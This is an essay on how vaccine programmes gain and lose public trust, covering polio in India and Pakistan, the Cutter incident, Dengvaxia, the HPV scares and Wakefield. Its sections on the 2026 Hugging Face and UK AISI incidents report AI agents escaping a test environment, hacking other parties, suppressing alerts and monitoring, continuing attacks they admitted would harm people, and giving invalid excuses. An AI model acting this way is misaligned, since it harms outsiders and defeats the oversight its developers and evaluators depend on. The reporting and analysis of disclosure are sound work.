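Muslim families in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, had similar suspicions, based on a worse experience. In the 1970s the Indian government had forced people with two or more children to be sterilised, and some communities believed that the polio drops continued the policy. *Understanding the role of power* describes rumours among Indian Muslims that the drops caused impotence and that manufacturers had grown the vaccine in pigs' kidneys, which would make it forbidden to them.

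Some doubts came from experience. The oral vaccine worked less well in Uttar Pradesh than elsewhere, so polio paralysed some children who had taken more than four doses. Parents also resented a government that sent vaccinators every few weeks but did not provide clean water or basic health care. Coates, Waisbord and colleagues (2013) report in *Successful polio eradication in Uttar Pradesh, India* that some refused the drops until they got other services. A few threw rubbish or boiling water at the vaccinators.

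In 2003 UNICEF and a group of charities set up the Social Mobilization Network, which hired more than 4,000 local people, mostly women, from the communities where resistance was strongest. Each worker looked after 400 to 500 households, visited them at least monthly, and kept a register of every pregnancy and child under five. During campaigns, the workers arranged announcements from mosques and temples, and went with vaccination teams to the homes those teams had marked as having an unvaccinated child. If a family still refused, the worker could bring someone they respected, such as a religious leader or a doctor. The network also ran health camps and taught mothers about common illnesses, which partly answered the complaint that officials cared only about polio.

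Weiss, Rahman and colleagues (2011), in *Outcomes of polio eradication activities in Uttar Pradesh, India*, compared areas that had mobilisers with other areas in the same blocks (groups of 100 to 150 villages) from January 2008 to September 2009. They measured how many children came to vaccination booths and how often reluctant or missed households ended up with every child vaccinated. The areas with mobilisers did as well as the others or better, although results varied considerably between districts. Without mobilisers, one would expect these areas to do worse than the others, because the network had placed mobilisers where more families resisted or were hard to reach.

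The comparison is not conclusive, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. The mobilisers were not assigned at random, they helped collect the data in their own areas, and some of the researchers worked for the project. The booth figure also compares turnout with the number of children vaccinated in the previous round, so it misses children the vaccinators never reach. But the design tends to understate the mobilisers' effect, because they worked in the harder areas.

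*Partition and Poliomyelitis* reports that Muslims accounted for more than half of India's polio cases from 2002 to 2007 and 38 percent in 2008. It attributes the drop to the network and a related strategy of winning over local leaders and providing basic services. The 2008 share was still far above Muslims' share of the population, which is about one in seven. The share could also have fallen without a drop in cases among Muslims, if cases rose among other children.

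The sharpest fall came later, when cases in Uttar Pradesh dropped from 602 in 2009 to 10 in 2010. India had its last case in January 2011. The mobilisers had already been at work for six years by 2009, so a vaccine that India introduced in 2010, which worked better against the two remaining types of the virus, probably explains much of the sudden drop. But the vaccine protected only the children who swallowed it, and every campaign in the state had to reach more than 40 million children, including those whose parents had once sent them away from home when the vaccinators were due.

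## What accidents and open admission do to trust

Kano's governor kept safe polio drops out of his state for almost a year. In the spring of 1955, an American polio vaccine gave children polio, but American parents soon went back to vaccinating. In Japan, uptake of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine fell almost to nothing in 2013 and stayed there for years, although nobody had shown that it did serious harm. The amount of harm a vaccine does is a poor guide to how much trust it loses. How officials responded, and how quickly, seems to explain part of the difference.

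### Two vaccines that did harm

On 12 April 1955 scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had protected children in a large trial. The US government licensed it the same day, and church bells rang. The vaccine was made from polio virus killed with formaldehyde, but Cutter Laboratories, one of its five manufacturers, failed to kill all the virus in some lots. Within two weeks, children who had received Cutter's vaccine started to develop paralysis.

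Isaacs (2021), in *Vaccine rollouts have always had doubters*, counts 200 children paralysed and 10 dead among 200,000 who received the vaccine. Other accounts also report ten deaths, but most of their other figures differ. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* says that 120,000 children received live virus, while *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives 164 people paralysed and 220,000 infected. The last figure is larger than either count of children injected, so it must include relatives and playmates who caught the virus from them.

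The surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, had Cutter recall its vaccine on 27 April. In early May he stopped the whole programme while federal scientists inspected the other manufacturers, then let it restart company by company. Isaacs writes that vaccination resumed with excellent uptake because parents feared polio more than the vaccine. He gives no uptake figures, but American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957, which would have been unlikely if many parents had stayed away.

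Fear of the disease is probably only part of the explanation. Officials could name the faulty product and take it off the market. Since polio usually shows itself within weeks, parents could also see fairly soon whether children who had the other companies' vaccine were staying well. A reassurance that proves right within a month gives people more reason for trust than one that nobody can check for years. Some damage lasted. The review traces part of the later distrust of drug companies to Cutter, and *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the affair, stresses the affair's continuing effect on product liability.

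In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue fever, to schoolchildren in the regions where dengue was worst. In November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had not previously been infected. The government suspended the programme. By then over 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

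That paper estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the children had already had dengue, so the warning applied to roughly 125,000 to 165,000 of them. But parents could not tell whether it applied to their own child. The vaccine also gave only partial protection to children who had been infected before, so some of them would still fall ill with dengue later. When a vaccinated child went to hospital, the vaccine might have made the illness worse or might have failed to prevent it. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for all such cases.

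Heidi Larson, who founded the Vaccine Confidence Project in London, and her colleagues happened to survey Filipinos in 2015, and they repeated the survey in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 percent, that they are safe from 82 to 21 percent, and that they are effective from 82 to 22 percent. The questions were about vaccines in general, so a problem with one product had damaged trust in all of them.

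A survey taken before and after an event cannot prove that the event caused the change. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, which uses the same group's data, shows that confidence also plummeted in Indonesia over these years. But in the Philippines, the timing and size of the fall make the dengue scare by far the most likely cause. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* reports that vaccination in general also dropped sharply there, which helped outbreaks of measles and polio to take hold. Confidence had partly recovered by late 2019 but was still below its 2015 level. Policymakers interviewed for *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* still described a long struggle.

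Sanofi's timing deserves more criticism than its openness, even though the collapse followed the company's admission. Some dengue specialists had warned of the danger in 2016, but the company's announcement came 19 months into the programme, which had already reached most of the children it was meant for. The Filipino parents heard of the risk too late to decide whether to accept it. They could only wait, while politicians spent the following months arguing over who was to blame.

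### The HPV scares in Japan and Ireland

Japan began funding HPV vaccine in 2010, and coverage among girls aged 12 to 16 reached 70 to 80 percent. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety scare that followed. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* published a story about a girl who had trouble walking and doing mathematics after her vaccination. A victims' group formed that month with support from politicians, doctors and lawyers, and videos of girls moving uncontrollably spread on television and online.

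The government's review committee examined the cases in May and found no sign that the vaccine was responsible. In June a WHO advisory committee affirmed that it was safe. Later that month the Japanese health ministry suspended its active recommendation of the vaccine anyway. It called the suspension temporary, and the vaccine remained free for any girl who asked. Within a year coverage was below 1 percent.

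Japanese parents heard that experts had found nothing wrong with the vaccine, then saw the ministry stop recommending it. They reasonably gave more weight to the decision, because the ministry had just reviewed the evidence. The ministry may have meant the pause as a precaution, but it could not pause publicly without seeming to know of a problem.

In December 2013 the committee came close to restoring the recommendation. It classified the symptoms as a "functional somatic syndrome", a condition with real symptoms but no physical damage that doctors can find, and concluded that the vaccine had not caused it. Newspapers ran headlines implying that the committee thought the symptoms were all in the girls' heads. The committee's explanation may well have been right, but families caring for a sick daughter felt insulted. For years afterward, the committee repeatedly found no link, but public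 pressure kept the recommendation suspended.

According to *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void*, the ministry told local governments in October 2020 to start sending families information about the vaccine. It announced the end of the "temporary" suspension in November 2021 and began recommending the vaccine again in April 2022, almost nine years after it had stopped. Ellingson and colleagues cite modelling studies estimating that the suspension will eventually lead to about 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

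Ireland's scare began in 2015, when parent groups said on social media that the vaccine had made their daughters ill. In December a national television station broadcast a documentary the groups had helped to make. Irish health officials did not use social media at the time, so the claims spread there unanswered. Coverage fell from above 85 percent to 55 percent in 2016. The European Medicines Agency, which licenses medicines for the European Union, found that the illnesses were no more common among vaccinated girls than one would expect without the vaccine.

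Irish officials kept offering the vaccine in schools throughout. In July 2017 the Irish Cancer Society launched an alliance of three dozen health and welfare organisations to promote it, and the health minister and senior politicians joined the campaign. The vaccine's best-known advocate was Laura Brennan, a young woman with cervical cancer, who talked publicly about her illness until she died of it in 2019. The parent groups had relied on the personal stories of girls who were ill, and Brennan answered with her own. Like the man wearing his slippers in Monrovia, she was obviously not profiting from what she said.

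Officials also made less visible changes to the programme after asking parents what they needed. Many wanted more time to look into the vaccine, so schools began sending leaflets home in April for injections due after the summer, and vaccination teams put off the first sessions to September or October. Parents also said they trusted health professionals and science teachers on the subject, so the health service wrote fact sheets for both.

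Ellingson and colleagues also include Denmark and Colombia. Denmark's scare came from newspapers and a television documentary. Colombia's came from an episode of mass psychogenic illness (symptoms that spread through a group without a physical cause) among more than 500 girls in one town.

| Country | Coverage before the scare | Lowest coverage | Coverage in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% |
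| Ireland | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% |
| Colombia | Above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% |
| Japan | 70–80% | 0% (2015) | 39% |

Denmark and Ireland both ran national campaigns from 2017 to 2019 in which cancer patients and professional bodies spoke for the vaccine. Both did better than Japan, where Ellingson and colleagues list the health ministry as the only body behind the response. But the comparison makes the campaigns look somewhat more effective than they were. Japan restarted only in 2022, so its 2024 figure comes two years into recovery, while Ireland's comes seven years after the alliance began. Ireland also vaccinates in schools, whereas Japanese families have to take their daughters to a clinic. The study's case histories were written by experts involved in each country's programme, who are likely to view their own campaigns favourably. Coverage fell before any campaign started, and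 the clearest difference between the countries is that it fell much further in Japan, where the government withdrew its recommendation.

### Reports of harm and payments for it

The European agency could answer the Irish parents because it compared the number of illnesses with the expected number. A reporting system alone does not make that comparison. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration set up in 1990, collects reports of illness after vaccination. Anyone may file one, including patients, parents and lawyers. Health workers must report certain events, and manufacturers must report any they learn of. Nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the illness, and VAERS once accepted an American doctor's test report that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system does not require proof because its purpose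 is to catch suspicions early.

VAERS reports are open to the public, so anyone can add up the deaths and present the total as the number of people a vaccine has killed. But the total includes deaths that would have happened without the vaccine. Roughly 9 in every 1,000 Americans die in a normal year. If a million people of all ages received a harmless vaccine on the same day, about 170 of them would be expected to die within a week, and every one of those deaths could properly be reported to VAERS. The number of reported deaths is therefore meaningful only when compared with the number expected without the vaccine. The count is also unreliable, because doctors fail to report many events, and a frightening news story can prompt a rush of reports about illnesses that nobody would otherwise have connected with the vaccine.

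The reporting system works when it is used properly. In 1999 it received about 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had been given RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine while researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated babies. They found that it did cause the blockage, in about 1 baby in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew it within months. Japan's ministry also paused a vaccine, but its experts had already looked for a problem and found none, so there was no pending study whose result could end the pause.

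The United States also has a fund for people injured by vaccines, and it goes back in part to Cutter. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but had to pay two injured children anyway. By the mid-1980s lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the business and raised fears of shortages. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the fund.

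Under the act, a family claims against the government rather than the manufacturer, and officials called special masters decide the case. A published table lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon each should appear. Someone whose illness fits the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government may show that something else did. Anyone else has to show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. Nobody has to prove fault. The awards are paid from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease it prevents, and the fund covers lawyers' fees even for many claims that fail. Claimants must go through this programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and a 2011 Supreme Court ruling barred most of the remaining lawsuits over vaccine design.

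Like reports, payments are easy to misread. About 60 percent of awards have come from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury, so the total paid out is a poor measure of the harm done.

The scheme's effect on trust is debatable. A government that pays injured people has admitted that vaccines sometimes injure, which makes its other statements more believable. Doctors and manufacturers also risk less by reporting a problem if the report does not lead straight to a jury. But protection from lawsuits removes one of the penalties that, in Lupia and McCubbins's model, give listeners a reason to believe a speaker. A parent may fairly ask why a company that is hard to sue would be careful. The answer has to be inspection and reporting, which the public mostly does not see.

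### Experiments on admitting drawbacks

The usual argument for admitting bad news is that people stop believing an authority they catch hiding something. The argument against is that bad news puts people off. Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and three colleagues tested both arguments in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

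Petersen and colleagues compared vague statements about a vaccine, meant to reassure, with open statements that disclosed either its good features or its drawbacks. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more and were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

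During an epidemic, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks immediately leads some people to turn it down, while any benefit comes later. The experiments measured what people said after reading a statement, so they cannot show whether the extra trust would have persuaded the same people to accept the next vaccine. A fall in acceptance is not always a loss, because some people are right to want a vaccine less once they know it has a serious drawback, and calibrated trust requires that they find out. The strongest result is that vagueness reduced trust and brought no benefit.

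In a British experiment from April 2021, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote messages designed to persuade people to take a COVID-19 vaccine so that they set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. British adults found the balanced version just as trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more so. The researchers did the same with messages about nuclear power plants, where most people also cannot check a safety claim, and the balanced version again seemed no less trustworthy. These results concern how trustworthy a message seems, so they do not contradict Petersen's finding about willingness to be vaccinated.

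People who already distrust a vaccine often say that officials hid things from them. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35 percent of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of that group, about 61 percent felt that key information was missing, such as the size of the vaccine's benefit or its harms, and 91 percent blamed communication they could not understand. These are people's own explanations for an opinion they already held, and may be partly rationalisation. But the complaint about clarity matters, because an authority can publish everything and still not be understood.

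Openness also makes an authority's silence more informative. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new product has a serious fault. One authority would reveal such a fault 90 percent of the time and another only 10 percent of the time, and neither ever reports a fault that does not exist. The chance of a fault falls to about 1 percent if the first authority reports nothing, but only to about 9 percent if the second does. People therefore have more reason to believe the first authority when it reports no faults, provided they know how readily it reveals them, which they can learn only by seeing it do so.

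### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It told the public that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into another company's servers, a very unwelcome admission for an AI developer to make.

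The following week METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, called on AI companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then gave access to three outsiders, two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent a total of six days at the company, unpaid, and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* the same day, and had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

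Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had the right to remove anything not already public, but had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they indicated it. Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week in July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not vouch for it, so it would have been a mistake to treat the two reports as confirming each other.

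According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the August reports revealed that the attack had involved roughly 700 agents, when people had previously thought there were one or two. The first announcement may have included everything OpenAI knew at the time, since its investigation was still going on in August, but the public did not learn the real scale until five weeks later. A second disclosure that is much worse than the first can lead people to expect a third, and on the day the reports appeared, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was already listing what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

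On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state, which began investigating after the attack, now calls it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising safety while it developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up the profits. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and cited its technical reports and the independent report as proof of an "extensive and transparent effort".

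The suit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October statement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its research report a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. In Petersen's experiments, admitting drawbacks reduced acceptance. A company that admits them may also have its words quoted against it in court.

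The suit may still be fair. If OpenAI told customers its systems were secure when it knew they were not, later honesty does not undo that. But other developers will notice that OpenAI published and was sued, and some of their lawyers will recommend publishing less.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". That figure needs some of the same care as a VAERS total. Coincidence is hardly a problem here, since there is little doubt that AI agents cause the incidents they take part in, but the figure lacks a denominator. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming in a different way from eighty in a hundred million, and the public cannot tell from the count alone which of these is closer to the truth.

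### The UK institute's report on its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had to make a similar admission a few weeks after OpenAI did. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute ended all test runs within an hour and published its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

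Before telling the public, it informed GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity had taken place. It worked with GitHub to contact the users involved and also contacted other affected parties. The people most exposed to the harm therefore heard about it in time to protect themselves, unlike the Filipino parents.

The report gave the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including 9 of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs of an OpenAI model. UK AISI warned that the numbers were small and the conditions unusual, because it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It found no resulting harm. Readers can still see that unsanctioned actions were more than a freak event in Mythos 5 and much rarer in the OpenAI model.

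The institute also admitted its own faults. It had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and in some runs it had set the task up wrongly, so that the task appeared to the model to have no legitimate solution. Such admissions matter more from an evaluator than from a developer, because the public has few other ways to learn whether the people who vouch for AI safeguards run a safe laboratory themselves.

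The second disclosure came on 23 October, when the evaluator and the developer each published an analysis of the incident. The evaluator's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had done it. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two organisations had agreed that a small number of researchers at each could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The two groups shared and discussed their findings while they worked, so the agreement between those findings is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

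Järviniemi and colleagues published results that reflect badly on Anthropic. They reported that Mythos 5 gave more invalid excuses for its behaviour than any other model they tested. They also reported that its worst inconsistency was to keep attacking after stating, when asked, that this would harm real people, and that most of the other models did the same. But they all work for the institute, and their report covers only the model's failings, leaving the institute's security to separate publications. An organisation investigating an accident in its own laboratory has an obvious reason to focus on the model rather than the laboratory.

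In August the institute had said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and by October it was sharing the transcripts with METR. Anthropic had already signed an agreement with METR covering four earlier incidents in its own testing, and describes METR's access as wide-ranging. METR is a small organisation, and by the autumn it was the outside investigator for OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government at once. If its judgement were poor, or if it came to depend on the goodwill of the companies that give it access, the same error could affect all of these reviews.

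Nobody has measured what either disclosure did to public trust. Americans already had so little trust in AI companies that a scandal could not have lowered it much. The Philippines was among the ten countries most confident in vaccines in 2015, so confidence there could fall much further.

AI has no equivalent of the system that American vaccine law set up in 1986. The Record noted in August that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it keeps the reports confidential, whereas anyone can search the vaccine reports in VAERS. No fund compensates people harmed by AI agents without requiring them to prove fault. In the British incident, a human maintainer kept the malicious code from reaching users by reading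 the proposed change and rejecting it.

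## How trusted channels in vaccination were misused or captured

Trust can also fail because someone exploits it, unlike in the Cutter recall and the Japanese HPV scare, where officials were trying to protect the people they advised. In Pakistan the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used vaccinators to try to get into a house where it thought Osama bin Laden was hiding. In Britain a doctor who warned parents about a vaccine did not disclose in his paper that he was working for a lawyer who wanted to sue its makers. In the United States a new health secretary dismissed every member of the committee that advises on vaccines and chose their replacements.

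An outsider can use a trusted channel for another purpose, an intermediary can hide an interest, or new people can take control of the intermediary. The first is misuse but not quite capture, because the nurses in Pakistan didn't know whom they were working for.

### The CIA's false vaccination campaign

Most Pakistani children get their vaccines on their doorstep. In most districts, teams bring polio drops for about three days every month, and local health workers, each responsible for about 150 homes, visit in between. The system depends on families opening the door to someone who wants to treat their baby.

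In the summer of 2010 the CIA received intelligence that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending troops into an allied country, and hoped to get it by comparing the DNA of children in the compound with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston that year. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city without the health authorities' knowledge. A few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether she collected any DNA.

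American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. For years the Pakistani Taliban had preached against vaccines on illegal radio stations and in radical mosques, calling polio drops a plot to sterilise Muslims. The ruse gave them a real case of a vaccinator working for a foreign power. In June 2012 a Taliban religious edict cited Afridi as a reason to suspect that polio workers "could also be spies".

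*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured how the revelation and the propaganda affected vaccination in Pakistan. It used a difference-in-differences design to test whether vaccination changed more after July 2011 in districts with more Taliban sympathisers. Comparing the country before and after that date would have mixed the effect with everything else that changed that year, and comparing districts at a single point in time would have mixed it with existing differences in wealth or religion.

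The study groups children by whether the news came early enough to affect their parents' decision to vaccinate. The share of Pakistani babies who have had polio drops rises during the first three months of life and then levels off, so parents seem to decide in those months. Children born after July 2011 count as fully exposed to the news, those born in the three months before as partly exposed, and older children as unexposed. For the measles vaccine, given at nine months, the partly exposed group covers a full year of births. The main comparison excludes partly exposed children.

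The economists compared districts by the share of the 2008 vote won by a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The coalition won 3 percent nationally but more than 20 percent in some districts. The vaccination data come from a government household survey of 18,795 children in 115 districts. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the entry on the vaccination card.

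In districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, vaccination rates fell 23 to 39 percent relative to districts at the 10th percentile. These are percentages of the rate itself, so if 60 of every 100 babies would otherwise have been vaccinated, a 23 percent fall leaves 46 and a 39 percent fall leaves 37.

The abstract of the working paper by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) reports a smaller decline, of 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The two ranges describe the same estimates in different units, and their ratio implies that the 90th and 10th percentile districts are a little under two standard deviations apart. An earlier version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2017), put the decline at only 9 to 13 percent per standard deviation. Both versions found a decline, but the estimate grew as the analysis developed, and the later exclusion of partly exposed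 children may be one reason.

Neither figure measures the fall in vaccination across Pakistan as a whole. Most districts gave the Islamist parties few votes, and the method cannot detect a loss of trust that hit every district equally. Babies in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support were vaccinated at about the same rates before and after the news, which is some evidence against a large loss of that kind.

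Official records show no difference in how often campaigns visited high-support and low-support districts after the news, so vaccinators don't seem to have stayed away from dangerous districts. Militants started attacking vaccination workers in July 2012, after all the children in the study had been born, though some were still at the age when parents decide whether to vaccinate. The data exclude the tribal areas, where the Taliban banned vaccination outright. Parents in the high-support districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor and more likely to use informal healers, which fits a loss of trust better than a shortage of vaccinators.

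Dividing the blame between the CIA and the Taliban is harder, because no district got the news without the propaganda. The propaganda clearly mattered. The declines were concentrated in districts where many people did not trust or follow the mainstream media, and they were larger for girls than for boys. The parents who held back their daughters were apparently acting on the sterilisation rumour. The ruse in Abbottabad did nothing to confirm that rumour, since it had nothing to do with fertility and the vaccine was safe as far as anyone knows. But the Taliban had turned out to be partly right about spies, and some parents seem to have then believed the rest of what they said. In the 2017 version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann calculated a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people reached by a message who act differently because of it. It was 24 to 27 percent, against a median of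 8 percent in a collection of other studies, most of them on advertising and political media.

Most of the harm fell on children. Each standard deviation increase in a district's Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more polio cases, enough to double the average number. In the violence that began in 2012, militants killed about 70 health workers, nearly all of whom must have had no connection to the CIA. A Pakistani court sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama. In May 2014 the White House announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again, but a parent in Karachi has no way to check whether the agency is keeping that promise.

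### Andrew Wakefield and the lawyers

On 28 February 1998 *The Lancet*, one of the world's leading medical journals, published a paper on 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. The parents or doctors of eight of the children linked the start of symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The paper stated that it had not proved a link. But at a press conference that week, lead author Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

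Parents had reasons to take Wakefield seriously. He was a doctor at a teaching hospital, a respected journal had published his work after peer review, and he seemed to be acting against his own profession's interest by warning the public. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, he looked both knowledgeable and friendly.

*The Lancet*'s readers did not know that a solicitor, Richard Barr, had hired Wakefield two years earlier to help build a case against the vaccine's makers. Some of the 12 children came from families who were seeking to sue. Wakefield eventually received more than £400,000 in fees from public legal aid money. The hospital's medical school had also filed a patent application, with Wakefield as an inventor, for a product that could have served as a standalone measles vaccine. The journalist Brian Deer began to expose these interests in *The Sunday Times* in February 2004. Richard Horton,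 the journal's editor, said then that he would not have published the part about MMR if he had known. Wakefield denied any conflict of interest.

An undisclosed payment does not make a finding false. The paid intermediary's endorsements, for example, were mostly correct, though they gave listeners little information. Better evidence discredited the link between MMR and autism. In 2002 a Danish study of 537,000 children found autism no more common among those who had received MMR. Ten of Wakefield's 12 co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in March 2004. In January 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and of putting children through invasive tests they did not need. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper the next month, 12 years after publication, because it falsely claimed that the children were ordinary consecutive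 referrals and that an ethics committee had approved the tests. The council then struck him off the medical register. Deer reported in 2011 that the paper had misdescribed all 12 cases. Wakefield has always denied fraud.

In England, 92 percent of children had received MMR by their second birthday in 1995–96. Coverage fell to 88 percent in 1998–99 and to a low of 80 percent in 2003–04, and did not pass 90 percent again until 2011–12. The decline was slow and was steepest after 2000, when newspapers began covering the story heavily. In December 2001 Tony Blair, then prime minister, refused to say whether his baby son had had the vaccine. He called it a private matter, but many people concluded that the boy had not had it.

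Uptake began to recover the following year, rising to 81 percent. Children who turned two in 2004–05 were mostly due their vaccine before or around the time Deer's first story appeared, so their parents cannot have been responding mainly to it. The Danish study and others like it, along with calmer press coverage, may have started the recovery, and exposing the payments perhaps helped to keep it going.

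The scare mostly harmed children who were toddlers at the time. England and Wales had 56 confirmed measles cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 produced more than 1,200 reported cases and one death, and many of the patients were teenagers whose parents had turned the vaccine down more than ten years earlier. The families who had hoped to sue did not get a case to trial before the legal aid authorities withdrew funding in 2003, after spending about £15 million. Media reports also link the 1998 paper to falling vaccination in several countries, as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann mention in their 2017 version.

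### The replacement of the American vaccine committee

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, has advised the CDC on who should get which vaccines and when. From 1972 federal law required it to meet in public. In the usual process, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), working groups review the evidence, the committee weighs benefits and harms in open session and votes, and the CDC director decides whether to adopt the result. Adopted recommendations affect what insurers pay for. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme provides free to children who might otherwise go without. The committee vouched for vaccines, as the Kenyan bishops might have done, and had some power over supply, as the Kano governor did.

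Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became health secretary in February 2025. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, citing conflicts of interest. He said the committee had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine" and that replacing all its members would restore public confidence. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted for a rotavirus vaccine had financial ties to companies developing such vaccines. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found omissions in 97 percent of the financial disclosure forms filed by CDC advisers.

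The complaint had a real history, but critics replied that it was out of date. The 97 percent figure was the share of forms with at least one omission across all the agency's committees in 2007, not the share of advisers with a conflict. A study in *JAMA* in August 2025 found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Members with a conflict declared it publicly and did not vote on the vaccine concerned. The committee had also decided against some vaccines, withdrawing its recommendation of RotaShield in 1999 and advising against the nasal flu vaccine in 2016 because it was not working well. Kennedy did not show that any particular member he dismissed had a disqualifying interest.

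Kennedy's replacements on the committee had interests of their own. Two of the first eight, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Kennedy had been entitled to a share of the fees from lawsuits over Merck's HPV vaccine, and said before his confirmation that he would pass it to his son. These interests were public, unlike Wakefield's, but they still make it hard to argue that the change removed financial interests from the committee's deliberations.

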